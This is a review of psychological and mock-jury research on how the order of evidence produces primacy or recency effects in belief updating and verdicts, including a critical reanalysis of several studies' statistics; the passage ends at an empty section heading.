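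Hogarth and Einhorn sorted earlier experiments by response mode and, according to Wojciechowski and colleagues, concluded that step-by-step judgment tends to produce recency. In Hogarth and Einhorn's own experiments, people judged whether a suspected cause, such as a bad connection in a faulty stereo speaker, was responsible for an outcome, and then received further evidence for or against it. Qiao and Lagnado report that Hogarth and Einhorn observed recency in complex tasks with both response modes.

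The persuasion experiments give mixed support to the prediction in the second row of the table. Wilson and Miller found strong recency in immediate judgments of a long trial recording, as predicted, but Miller and Campbell did not find it with the same recording.

### Averaging numbers and weighing testimony

The clearest evidence that it matters how people are asked for a judgment comes from a task that involves no arguments. In 1964, the psychologist Norman Anderson read two-digit numbers aloud and asked people to guess the average so far after each one. The most recent numbers had too much influence on their guesses. Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, asked for only one guess, at the end, and found that the earliest numbers had too much influence.

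In one experiment, 17 students heard sets of six numbers, one every two seconds, and had five seconds to guess the average. Each set contained three high numbers (100 to 200) and three low ones (5 to 50), and the true average was always 95.8. One set was 183, 169, 175, 20, 18 and 10. On average, the students guessed 101.2 for this set when the high numbers came first and 80.6 when the low numbers came first. Across all six sets, the guesses averaged 101.7 and 85.1, a primacy effect of 16.6. In a second experiment, the effect was 14.0 when the high and low numbers were far apart and 8.2 when they were closer together.

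The underlying bias in weighting was modest, although Hendrick and Costantini described these effects as strong. The effect looks large because the high numbers averaged about 165 and the low ones about 26. If the students' guesses were weighted averages, a difference of 16.6 implies that the first three numbers received about 56% of the weight and the last three about 44%.

Research on first impressions had followed the same pattern. When an experimenter reads out a list of adjectives describing a person and asks for one evaluation at the end, people who hear the favourable adjectives first usually give the better evaluation. Hendrick and Costantini point out that this primacy effect disappeared or turned into recency when people rated the person after each adjective, had to recall the adjectives, or simply said each one aloud. Because saying a word aloud doesn't commit anyone to an opinion,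 this suggests that step-by-step judgment reduces primacy partly by making people attend to later items they would otherwise skim, an explanation that the belief-adjustment equation doesn't include. The explanation also fits Luchins's experiments, in which a warning about first impressions was enough to turn primacy into recency.

In one of the earliest studies of order effects with legal evidence, Anderson (1959) asked people for successive judgments as they received prosecution and defence evidence in different orders. The study found recency, as studies with numbers do, and Furnham (1986) found the same. Both findings fit the model, but showing that the response mode caused the recency requires a comparison group that judges the same case once, at the end.

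Kerstholt and Jackson (1995), in *Judicial decision making*, examined both the order of evidence and the background information available to the person judging. Their 1998 journal version reported both primacy and recency. These results are hard to reconcile with any general law that favours one side of a trial, but they are what we would expect if the direction of the effect depends on the conditions of judgment.

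### Does training or experience remove the effect?

Several later experiments tested the model's prediction of recency for conflicting evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in subjective value. This agrees with the product formula, in which the order effect grows with the strength of the items on both sides. The recency persisted after training to help people understand the task better.

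Learning from experience did not remove the effect either. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial using two pieces of probabilistic information, a route and an identification signal. They learned how reliable this information was from many examples, stating their belief about each plane and then receiving feedback. The results generally agreed with the model's predictions. This makes it harder to blame order effects on unfamiliar word problems, where participants must guess how much each piece of evidence should count.

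The contrast rule is not the only possible explanation for a recency effect, however. Another is base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to what one believed before the latest evidence. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, found support for a model in which this tendency shapes beliefs as evidence accumulates. In the invented gardener's case, the neighbour's identification had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the phone record had one of 1/3. Suppose the judge takes the square root of the current odds before multiplying by each new ratio, which halves the weight of prior belief on a logarithmic scale. The judge then ends at 40% if the prosecution goes first and 70% if it goes last, when the correct answer is 57%.

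The explanations make different predictions for evidence that all points the same way. With likelihood ratios of 4 and 2, the neglectful judge ends at 80% if the stronger item comes first and 85% if it comes last, while the evaluation form of the belief-adjustment model predicts no gap. Accounting researchers, including Ibrahim and Shehata, have taken an interest in this prediction because auditors often receive a run of good or bad news about the same account. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reflects the same interest. Evidence that all points the same way also tests the model more strictly than mixed evidence does, because both explanations predict recency when the evidence is mixed.

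### A weak case can help the other side

Most belief-updating experiments present separate items of evidence. In a trial or a debate, a judge hears a whole case from each side and knows that each side has probably used its best material. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments on this situation. A case that people judged to be weak support for its own side when they considered it alone often increased their confidence in the opposing side when they heard it second. This was more likely when the first case was stronger.

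The belief-adjustment equation cannot produce this result, because a defence case that favours innocence when heard alone has negative strength, and a negative item can only lower the belief in guilt. McKenzie and colleagues proposed that people compare a case with a demanding standard for how strong it should be, which can shift. In their account, a defence that falls below the standard counts against the defendant.

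A Bayesian judge could make a similar inference. Suppose that someone would usually have seen an innocent person in the gardener's position elsewhere, so only 20% of innocent people would have nothing better to offer than a phone record, compared with 60% of guilty people. Learning that the phone record is the *whole* defence should triple the odds of guilt, even though the record alone suggests innocence. This reasoning applies equally in either order once the judge has heard both cases in full. An order effect arises only if the first case changes the standard that the judge applies to the second.

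In the invented trial, such a shift would hurt the gardener's weak defence more when the defence followed a strong prosecution than when it came first, so it would push the order gap towards primacy. This may partly explain why the order gap in McKenzie and colleagues' study was only three points, but the contrast rule can also explain a gap that small. If the prosecution had a strength of 0.6 and the defence only 0.05, the rule would predict a gap of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or three points. A lopsided pair of cases can therefore hide an order effect in beliefs as well as in verdicts.

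### The same evidence with two ways of asking

To compare the response modes directly, Qiao and Lagnado gave online participants eight pieces of evidence, four for the prosecution and four for the defence. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of killing her two baby sons, whose conviction was overturned by the Court of Appeal in 2003. Participants read one side's evidence and then the other's, and the order within each side was fixed. At each judgment, they gave a probability of guilt and a verdict, and estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not.

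In the first study, 81 people judged step by step, answering these questions after every piece of evidence. Another 78 answered only after each complete set of four. Qiao and Lagnado call this second arrangement end-of-sequence judgment, although it included a midway judgment, which they needed as a starting point for calculating what Bayes' rule implied about the second set. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once.

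| Condition | Average rated guilt, prosecution last / first | Order gap (estimated 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step throughout | 67% / 48% | 19 points (9 to 29) |
| One judgment after each set | about 55% / 50% | about 5 points (−6 to 15) |
| First set step by step, second set all at once | 60.7% / 55.4% | 5.3 points (−4 to 15) |

Qiao and Lagnado found a significant difference between the orders only in the first row. They did not report intervals, so the ones shown are estimated from their test statistics. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, so the 19-point gap and its t of 3.63 imply a standard error of about 5 points. The group that judged after each set was nearly the same size, so its t of 0.93 implies a gap of about 5 points. This null result is less conclusive than its p-value of .983 suggests. A t of 0.93 would normally give a p of about .35, so the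 reported value must include a correction for multiple comparisons.

Qiao and Lagnado give t-values without signs, so the direction of that 5-point gap has to be inferred. People who heard the prosecution first rated guilt at 50%, while Bayes' rule, applied to their own estimates, implied 63%, which puts the midpoint at about 56%. In the group that heard the prosecution last, the actual and implied ratings were nearly the same, and their midpoint was close to that of the first group. The actual rating in that group must therefore have been around 55%, so this null result also leans towards recency.

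Combining the two null results gives a gap of about 5 points in the average ratings, with an interval from −2 to 12. That is compatible with no order effect or with one large enough to matter in a close case. If convictions and acquittals split about evenly, the chi-squared statistics for the verdicts correspond to conviction gaps of roughly 28 percentage points for step-by-step judgment, 10 for one judgment after each set and 8 in the second study. Only the largest was statistically significant. The two smaller gaps are about what one would expect from a 5-point shift in the average ratings, which is around 0.2 standard deviations here.

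The difference between the response modes is uncertain. The order gap was about 14 points larger with step-by-step judgments than with one judgment per set, but the margin on that comparison is about ±15 points. Qiao and Lagnado report a significant interaction between order, response mode and stage (p = .005), but it includes the judgments midway through the case as well as the final ones. It shows that opinions moved differently in the two groups between the middle and the end, and is weaker evidence that the final order gaps differed.

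### Which prediction fails?

The step-by-step result agrees with Hogarth and Einhorn's model. The model also predicts recency in complex tasks even when people judge only at the end, but Qiao and Lagnado found no significant recency in end judgments on a task that they say meets the definition of complex. They suggest that people given all the evidence at once build it into a coherent story, as Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed in their work on jurors, and that the order of the two sides then matters little.

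The intervals are also consistent with recency that was smaller but still present. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their task may not have been complex enough to make people update as they went. However, treating the task as simple would not reconcile the model with the results, because the model would then predict primacy when people give one judgment at the end, and the combined interval allows only about 2 points of primacy.

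The midway judgment creates another difficulty for the model. Someone who gives an opinion after each set of evidence is judging step by step, in two large steps instead of eight small ones. In the evaluation form of the model, grouping items into a set doesn't change the gap if the set is as strong as its items combined. But a 19-point gap requires each side's evidence to have a combined strength of about 0.44, while a 5-point gap requires only about 0.22. The model could fit both results if people gave evidence less weight when they received it as a set, but it doesn't explain why they would.

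Asking a question between the two sides also had different effects in different studies. It was enough to produce recency among the German believers in homeopathy, but Qiao and Lagnado's participants gave a full judgment midway and showed at most a modest effect. Engel and colleagues' mock jurors showed recency even when they had stated no provisional opinion. A midway opinion therefore seems unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for recency. The difference may again depend on whether the question concerns the source of the evidence or the claim itself.

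Qiao and Lagnado concluded from their second study that the *last* set has to be judged step by step for recency to appear. They did not run the most direct test of this, in which people judge the first set all at once and the last one piece by piece. The second study also used new participants, who were not randomly assigned alongside the other groups. People who judged step by step throughout answered 32 questions about the case, while those who judged after each set answered 8. The step-by-step group may have paid more attention to each piece of evidence because they had to estimate its probability twice, so the study can't separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of close inspection.

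### How each step can look right and the result still depend on order

Qiao and Lagnado also compared each rating with the one implied by Bayes' rule, given the person's previous rating and own estimates of the evidence. In the step-by-step group, the actual and implied ratings did not differ significantly at any single stage. People who judged a whole set at once were often further from the implied rating. In the second study, those who heard the defence last rated guilt at 55% when their own estimates implied 70%. Those who heard the prosecution last rated it at 61% when their estimates implied 49%, though this difference was not significant (p = .067). Both groups moved further towards the side they had just heard than their own estimates justified.

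The step-by-step group followed Bayes' rule more closely and also had the largest order effect, although the rule itself leaves no room for one. People may have judged a piece of evidence to be stronger when it came later. Each update would then be consistent with that person's estimates, but the estimates would depend on order. The estimated strength of a single item, like the petrol receipt, can legitimately depend on the order, but the strength of the evidence as a whole should not.

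Another possibility is that small errors at each step accumulated. A judge can make a series of updates that each look reasonable and still reach a conclusion that depends on which side spoke last. The step-by-step comparison was lenient because the calculation restarted from the person's latest stated belief at each stage. By the eighth piece of evidence, it tested only whether the last small adjustment was reasonable, and any bias from the first seven was already part of the starting point. The test was harder for the group that judged whole sets, who had to combine four pieces of evidence in one adjustment. Across all stages, the step-by-step ratings differed from the implied ones (p = .004), and the difference varied with both order and stage (p < .001).

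## Mock-jury experiments

In a mock-jury experiment, people study evidence from a trial, usually an invented one, and decide the case as if they were jurors. Most of these experiments have found that order matters, but the direction of the effect varies. Stone (1969) found primacy, as did Pennington (1982) in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972), Costabile and Klein (2005), Price and Dahl (2014) and Charman and colleagues (2016) found recency. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), a series of four experiments, also found recency.

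Two papers give much fuller figures than the rest, and both point to recency. Engel and colleagues ran two experiments on a theft case. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022) gave law students a murder case and had predicted primacy.

Reviewers of the older experiments usually state which side gained but not by how much, so several rows of the table give only the direction of the effect.

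| Experiment | Participants | What differed between groups | Direction | Gap in rated guilt | Gap in convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone (1969) | Mock jurors | Which side's case came first | Primacy | – | – |
| Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) | Mock jurors | Which side came first, and whether each side built up to its strong arguments or began with them | Recency in three of four conditions | – | – |
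| Pennington | Mock jurors | Order of witnesses and of their testimony | Primacy | – | Most convictions with the strongest witnesses for guilt first |
| Costabile and Klein (2005) | Mock jurors | Whether the first or the last witness gave the key incriminating evidence | Recency | – | More convictions with it last |
| Price and Dahl (2014) | Mock jurors | Order and strength of an alibi and an eyewitness | Recency | Strong evidence counted for more when last | – |
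| Charman and colleagues (2016) | Mock jurors | Order of DNA evidence and an alibi | Recency overall | The last item counted for more | – |
| Engel and colleagues, Study 1 | 221 | Incriminating evidence first, or interleaved | Recency | 7 to 12 points | 8 points, not significant |
| Engel and colleagues, Study 2 | 332 | Both block orders, and interleaved | Recency | 11 to 15 points | About 25 points |
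| *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* | Mock jurors | Whether strong or weak evidence came last | Recency | – | More convictions with strong evidence last |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 407 law students | Both block orders, and two interleaved orders | Recency | 10 points (d = 0.42) | Not significant |

Study 1 by Engel and colleagues compared one block order with an interleaved order, so it measured only part of the difference between the two opposite block orders.

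### Order of cases and order of witnesses

The experiments varied different things. Stone and Walker's team changed which side's case came first. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and changed the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. His primacy effect therefore mainly helps a prosecutor decide which witness to call first, and is only weak evidence on whether the prosecution gains by going before the defence.

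Pennington designed his experiment as a reply to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who had claimed that recency pervades criminal trials. He argued that earlier simulations were too unlike a courtroom to support that claim. The 2021 series comes closest to contradicting him, because it also varied the position of the strong evidence. In its first two experiments, people read about a homicide trial with two strong pieces of evidence, a fingerprint and a video confession, and two weak ones, a DNA result and an eyewitness. The next experiment made the DNA strong and the fingerprint weak. People still convicted more often when the last item was strong, so the effect depended on the strength of the evidence and not its type. A final experiment, with a different trial and six items, was meant to make primacy more likely, but people again showed recency.

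The length of the case may explain the disagreement. Pennington raised this possibility when discussing his result. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts a tendency towards primacy in long series of evidence, but a trial with four or six items is short.

The 2021 result does not fit the model easily, though. If the weak items still pointed towards guilt, all the evidence pointed the same way, and the evaluation form of the model predicts no order effect in that case. A juror who averages the evidence would show an order effect, since a shaky eyewitness after a video confession pulls the average down. A juror who gives too little weight to what he believed before the latest item would also show one.

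The design of Stone's experiment may explain its primacy effect. According to Engel and colleagues' review, his mock jurors read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and marked another. Before their final decision, they heard a forceful speech from the prosecution, whichever side had gone first. When the prosecution's case came first, the speech reminded jurors of evidence they had begun to forget, but when it came second, the speech repeated evidence they had just read. That alone could make the prosecution do better by going first. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that step-by-step judgment produces recency, because Stone's jurors gave an opinion after each case and still showed primacy.

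Costabile and Klein moved a single piece of critical incriminating evidence from the first witness to the last. They propose that people put off judging the case as a whole until asked for a verdict, then rely on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, which is usually the latest. This explanation is plausible for one vivid item but less so for whole cases, because memory and opinion were only weakly related in Wilson and Miller's experiment with a recorded trial.

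### A theft from a company safe

Engel and colleagues used a case in which a company accuses its employee Hans H. of stealing €5,200 from the office safe. Only eight people could open the safe, and a technician was 99% sure that he had seen Hans hurrying out of the accounts office around the time of the theft. In Hans's favour, a manager saw him at a school event 46 minutes after someone last opened the safe. The drive there takes 45 to 50 minutes, and he had also changed his clothes. Participants read each item of evidence on a screen and could not go back. They then decided the case under an American instruction on reasonable doubt.

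In Study 2, participants read the incriminating items first, the exonerating items first, or the two kinds interleaved. About half also had to state a provisional verdict halfway through. The figures below are fitted values from the regressions in the 2017 preprint.

| Order of evidence | Leaned towards conviction at the halfway point | Estimated guilt, without / with provisional verdict | Convictions, without / with provisional verdict |
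|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 54% / 53% | 28% / 33% |
| Interleaved | 27% | 65% / 60% | 41% / 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 69% / 64% | 55% / 58% |

Averaged over people who did and did not state a provisional verdict, the conviction rate was about 30% when the exonerating evidence came last and 56% when the incriminating evidence came last. The sample sizes of the statistical tests imply that these groups had 89 and 119 members, so the 26-point gap has a margin of about ±13 points, and even a 13-point gap would matter to a defendant.

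The interleaved order fell between the two block orders on both measures. Its conviction rate was 12 points above one block order and 14 below the other. Estimated guilt was closer to that of the group that read the incriminating evidence last, and not significantly different from it. This makes interleaving a reasonable compromise for a court that cannot decide which side should finish, though it is hard to tell from this study whether the interleaved order was neutral. In Study 1, the interleaved order ended on an exonerating item preceded by two incriminating ones. Participants who read it still thought Hans more likely to be guilty than those who read all the exonerating items last, so the last few items mattered, not just the final one.

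Engel and colleagues also calculated from the evidence that the probability of Hans's guilt was above 99.9%. Every group was far below this figure, and the closest was the group that heard the incriminating evidence last. Letting the defence finish therefore took these jurors further from the calculated answer. Engel and colleagues still argue that the defendant should have the last word, because under the presumption of innocence a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. Accuracy alone would not justify that conclusion in this case, but letting the defence finish would have improved accuracy if the evidence had pointed to innocence.

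### What a provisional verdict does

If stating a view commits people to it, giving a provisional verdict should favour whichever side goes first. Lawyers have reason to worry about this, since German judges, for example, must decide whether a charge is plausible before they allow a trial.

Engel and colleagues found no sign of this. In Study 2, the gaps between the two block orders were somewhat smaller with a provisional verdict, but they still favoured the side heard last. The gap in estimated guilt was 4 points smaller, with a margin of about ±14, so a provisional verdict might have removed the whole recency effect or made it considerably larger. The safer conclusion is that it did not turn recency into primacy.

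Engel and colleagues also argue in their preprint that participants "correct" for the bias in what they have read so far. People who leaned towards conviction at the halfway point gave final estimates of guilt about 24 points higher than those who leaned towards acquittal. Starting with the incriminating evidence made people 49 percentage points more likely to lean towards conviction, which by itself would have raised their final estimates by about 12 points (0.49 × 24). Instead, they finished 11 points lower than the group that had started with the exonerating evidence. Something else must have lowered their estimates by about 23 points, and Engel and colleagues interpret this as a correction.

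The fall could simply be the effect of reading the other half of the evidence. Anyone who has seen only incriminating items should lean less towards guilt after seeing the exonerating ones, even without being aware of any bias. If order had made no difference in the end, the fall would have been 12 points, just enough to cancel the head start, but it was almost twice that. On this reading, participants overshot, and the overshoot is the recency effect. The calculation takes the 24 points at face value, although participants chose their own leanings, and someone who finds eyewitnesses convincing will lean towards guilt both halfway through and at the end.

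Discussing the evidence in a group may affect jurors more than privately marking which side they favour. Some American states allow jurors to discuss the evidence before the trial is over. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* explains that researchers expected this to help the side that presents first, because jurors would commit themselves before hearing the other side. The experiment found the reverse. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, discussion shifted verdicts by 26.5 percent towards the evidence that came after it. The researchers thought that juries treated everything before the discussion as "already covered" and concentrated on what was new. Jurors who privately mark a leaning have not gone over the evidence together, which might be why Engel and colleagues saw no such change.

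### The preprint and the published article

*Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), the published version of the preprint, uses the same two samples and reports the same recency effects. *Brain Lessons*, a Temple Law School commentary for trial lawyers, quotes the published conviction rates for Study 1 as 32% with the incriminating evidence first and 40% with interleaving. The preprint's regressions imply the same two rates when averaged over people who did and did not state a provisional verdict.

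The argument changed more than the numbers did between the preprint and the journal article. The preprint is about criminal procedure, and its title is a recommendation to lawmakers. The article is mostly about psychological theory and mentions procedure only as something that might follow if the results hold more generally. The preprint made no prediction about direction, because earlier studies conflicted, but it suggested that a provisional verdict might tilt people towards primacy. In the article this suggestion became a formal hypothesis, which the data did not support. The result went against the expectation in both versions, so the change makes little difference to how much one should trust it.

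The theory concerned coherence, people's tendency to adjust their view of each piece of evidence until it all fits one story. To measure it, Engel and colleagues had participants rate similar clues twice, first in unrelated stories, such as one in which a witness identifies the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk, and again after the verdict. Participants had shifted their ratings by a modest but consistent 4 to 5% of the scale, towards their own verdict rather than the story suggested by the first half of the evidence. The shift was about the same size in every order, and the article reports that it did not account for the order effect.

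### Law students and a murdered taxi driver

Maegherman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would cling to their first belief, because contradictory evidence is uncomfortable and playing it down is the easiest way to relieve the discomfort. They tested this on a case in which someone shoots a taxi driver and the police arrest a man running nearby. The evidence was an eyewitness, a hair, shoeprints and camera footage. Each came in an incriminating and an exonerating version, and the researchers had pretested them to check that they were about equally strong.

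Each student read four items of evidence in two pairs. They rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100 and chose whether to convict, once before the evidence and again after each pair.

| Order of the four items | Before the evidence | After the first pair | After the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incriminating, then two exonerating | 46.4 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Two exonerating, then two incriminating | 48.0 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
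| Alternating, ending on an exonerating item | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 |
| Alternating, ending on an incriminating item | 47.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

Halfway through, the two block groups were 44 points apart in the direction of the evidence they had read. By the end, they were 10 points apart in the opposite direction, toward the side they had read second (d = 0.42, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.75). For comparison, students who read four incriminating items finished at 86, and students who read four exonerating items finished at 14. The order gap is therefore about a seventh of the largest difference that the evidence itself could make.

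Each of these groups had about 70 students. A comparison of that size reliably detects only effects of about d = 0.47 or more, so the significant result of 0.42 could easily overstate the true effect. The researchers also disclosed that they had used a simpler analysis than the one they registered. The change is less worrying because the result contradicted their prediction.

Maegherman and colleagues combined the two interleaved groups and found that the combined group did not differ significantly from either block group. They therefore suggested that the order of a Dutch trial, which roughly alternates between the prosecution and the defence and ends with the suspect speaking, should not affect how judges see the evidence. But the averages in their table show that the two interleaved groups finished 12 points apart, at 54.6 and 42.7, and that each favoured the side whose item came last.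 The researchers did not report a test of this gap. The standard deviations imply a margin of about ±8 points, and the comparison was chosen after seeing the numbers. About 3 points of the gap were also there by chance before the groups saw any evidence.

On this reading, the interleaved and block orders that ended on an exonerating item gave nearly the same result (42.7 and 42.3), as did the two orders that ended on an incriminating item (54.6 and 52.5). Combining the two interleaved groups hid the effect because their gaps were in opposite directions. The Dutch sequence would then favour the defence.

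If all the items are equally strong and the belief-adjustment model is set to reproduce the 10-point gap between the block orders, it predicts a gap of only 5 points between the interleaved orders. The observed gap was 12 points, but its margin runs from 4 to 20, so the data cannot reject the model. They do show that interleaving doesn't eliminate the gap when each side has only two items. One side still goes last, and most of the gap appeared after the first pair and then stayed the same. Alternating smaller items more often might work better, but no study in the table tested that.

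### Ratings that move and verdicts that don't

The order of evidence had no significant effect on whether Maegherman and colleagues' students would convict (p = .461). The researchers were tentatively optimistic that the last item might slightly shift a rating without being strong enough to change a decision. Their result is weak support for this, because one should expect only a small change in verdicts from their ratings.

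The size of that change depends on how sure the students needed to be to convict. If they convicted at a guilt rating of 75 or more, about 15% would have done so with the incriminating evidence last and 9% with it first, given the averages and spreads in the two block groups and assuming roughly normal ratings. With 70 people in a group, a gap of 6 percentage points is too small to detect, because the margin of error on the gap is more than ±10 points. If they needed a rating of 90, the expected gap would be only 2 points.

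The case was closer in Engel and colleagues' experiment, where jurors convicted about 45% of the time. Their estimates of guilt shifted by about half a standard deviation, only slightly more than the law students' did, but the gap in conviction rates was 26 points. The two experiments therefore seem less contradictory than they would if we compared only their statistical significance. They differ mainly in how many jurors were close to changing their minds.

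Legal training may have shifted that point. The law students rated exonerating evidence as more important to their decision than incriminating evidence (59.8 against 53.2 out of 100), although people in the pretests had found the incriminating versions slightly stronger. Maegherman and colleagues suggest that law students may lean towards innocence because some will become defence lawyers.

In Engel and colleagues' data, participants who had given a provisional verdict were about 23 points more likely to convict if they read the incriminating evidence last rather than first, even when they gave the same estimate of guilt and had leaned the same way. Engel and colleagues call this a second correction for the one-sided start. It may instead be that a single percentage is a rough measure of what someone thinks, and the verdict reflects some of what it misses. If so, experiments that rely on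 ratings alone may slightly underestimate how much order matters.

Saad ran two experiments, with 224 and 288 people, and also found different results for culpability ratings and verdicts. In the first, which used a stabbing case, order affected some participants' ratings on a culpability scale, while the strength of the prosecution's arguments significantly influenced verdicts.

### Why the results conflict

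One early explanation of why order effects differ between studies is that people show recency when they see witnesses in person and primacy when they read the evidence. Crimiscope, a Swiss criminology bulletin, credits this idea to Insko but points out that Weld and Roff (1938) and Costabile and Klein both found recency with written material. Engel and colleagues' participants and Maegherman and colleagues' students also showed recency, and they read everything on a screen.

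The timing of the judgment and what jurors already know better predict whether recency or primacy appears. When Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked for a probability of guilt after every witness statement, they found recency. When they asked only at the end, they found recency among people given background information about the case and primacy among those who were not. Qiao and Lagnado found clear recency only with step-by-step judgment. The effect of background information might help explain why experiments with similar materials disagree, because experimenters differ in how much they tell jurors at the start and often don't treat it as a variable.

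#### Who answers whom

Insko (1962) gave mock jurors a prosecution statement and a defence statement. Each statement either presented only its own side's evidence or also rebutted the other side's. The second speaker gained an advantage only if he rebutted the first speaker's evidence and the first speaker had not rebutted his. When the jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a first speaker who rebutted the other side's evidence beat a second speaker who did not.

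In both cases, the side that answered its opponent won, and position mattered less. This suggests that some of the apparent recency effect is an advantage from rebuttal. Engel and colleagues and Maegherman and colleagues removed most of this advantage by fixing the texts in advance, yet they still found recency, so rebuttal cannot be the whole explanation.

A side can also get some of the benefit of going first without presenting its evidence first. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) found that the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. But Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) found that a long defence opening reduced convictions only when the prosecution's was brief. A primacy effect for opening statements is compatible with a recency effect for evidence, since jurors can use an early preview to interpret the evidence and still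 give the most weight to the last items.

#### Which jurors

In Kassin and colleagues' experiment, jurors who enjoy effortful thinking showed primacy and the others showed recency. In Saad's study, by contrast, people low in this trait were more prone to an order effect on the culpability scale, while people high in it judged by the strength of the arguments.

The trait matters in both findings, but they have different implications for choosing a judge. If Saad is right, thoughtful jurors are a remedy, and if Kassin and colleagues are right, they have the opposite bias from less thoughtful jurors. The difference in material may explain this. Kassin and colleagues' jurors had to interpret ambiguous material, in which a thoughtful person who has just heard an explanation can find a lot of support for it. Saad's jurors could compare strong arguments with weak ones, which gives a thoughtful person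 a better basis for judgment. If so, a mixed group of jurors might show primacy on one case and recency on another without anyone changing how they think.

#### Reading the evidence and weighing it

Charman and colleagues (2016) distinguished between how people interpret each item of evidence and how they weigh the items together. They gave mock jurors DNA evidence and an alibi, and measured what the jurors thought of each item and how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. The first item affected jurors' view of the second, a primacy effect, but the second did not change their view of the first. The last item had more influence on the overall judgment, a recency effect. The same person can therefore show both effects when judging a case.

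Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo studied the first of these biases in experiments described in Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. They had 248 college students read materials from mock trials. According to Newswise, 75% of the students distorted new evidence in favour of whichever verdict they were leaning towards at the time. So did 85% of 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse, and the distortion in this group was about twice as large.

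An invented example shows how the two biases combine. Suppose each side has one item worth 100. The juror marks the second item down by 10% because it conflicts with the impression from the first, and counts the first item at only 80% of its value in the final tally. The second side then gets 90 and the first side 80, a recency effect. If the juror instead marks the second item down by 30%, the second side gets 70 and the first side 80, a primacy effect, even though both biases are still present.

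The evidence on the reading stage is mixed. Price and Dahl (2014) found that strong evidence presented last also changed how people evaluated the individual items, whereas Charman and colleagues found that later evidence did not change how people evaluated earlier evidence. Maegherman and colleagues found that the order changed students' ratings of guilt but not how important they thought each item had been. They asked about importance at the very end, when the students may have been explaining a decision they had already made.

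If Carlson and Russo's courthouse figures are typical, prospective jurors distort new evidence more than students do, which would push them towards primacy. The recency found in samples of mostly young, educated people could then be weaker among actual jurors.

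## Studies of professional judges and more realistic trials

Most mock-jury experiments used students and other volunteers with no practice in deciding cases. Judges have legal training and experience weighing two sides, so order might affect them less. Two research teams, one in Switzerland and one in Poland, have tested this.

### A filmed trial for every criminal judge in Switzerland

For *Serial Effects of Evidence on Legal Decision-Making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent a film and a questionnaire to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland in November 2006. The film showed a 20-minute fictional trial of a driver accused of injuring a motorcyclist through negligence and failing in his duties after the accident. A forensic expert testified that paint samples from the defendant's car and the motorcycle very probably matched. A friend of the defendant gave him an alibi, and a teacher who did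 not know him testified to seeing a car of a different colour.

The researchers made a version for each of the six possible orders of these witnesses. They received 208 replies, one without a verdict. Kuhn and Enescu (2007) give the verdicts for each order in *Sentencing*, their earlier report to the Swiss research funder.

| Order of witnesses | Judges | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, friend, teacher | 42 | 7 (17%) |
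| Friend, expert, teacher | 35 | 0 |
| Friend, teacher, expert | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Expert, teacher, friend | 32 | 8 (25%) |
| Teacher, expert, friend | 41 | 10 (24%) |
| Teacher, friend, expert | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The difference in conviction rates was borderline significant (p = .05), mainly because nobody in the second group convicted. If the true rate had been 17% in every order, the chance that at least one of these groups would have no convictions would have been only about 2%.

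To get larger groups, Kuhn and Enescu combined the orders in which a given witness had the same position.

| Witness | Convictions when heard first / second / third | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (prosecution) | 20% / 13% / 19% | .47 |
| Friend with the alibi (defence) | 10% / 16% / 25% | .09 |
| Teacher (defence) | 20% / 25% / 9% | .04 |

The published finding of recency is based on the teacher. Judges convicted 11 percentage points less often when they heard him last than when they heard him first, with a margin of error of about ±11 points. The friend helped the defendant most when judges heard him first, and this primacy effect of about 15 points is at least as large as the teacher's recency effect. One p-value of .04 from three tests is also weak evidence.

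The expert was the only prosecution witness, so his position determined whether the prosecution's evidence came before or after all of the defence's. The conviction rates were 20% and 19%, which showed no advantage from going last, but the margin of about ±14 points leaves room for a substantial effect in either direction. In every version, the defendant repeated his alibi after the last witness, so the prosecution never had the last word.

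When the teacher spoke immediately after the expert and the friend came last, 25% of judges convicted. This counts against the possibility that the teacher's evidence carried more weight when it could rebut the expert's, since a car of a different colour directly contradicts a paint match. In the 2007 report, judges rated the teacher's evidence as more favourable to the defendant when he spoke last (p = .01). That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in Enescu and Kuhn's published abstract that the perceived strength of a witness's evidence was not associated with its order effect. Judges gave these ratings after their verdicts, so some may have been justifying an acquittal.

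### What a low response rate allows

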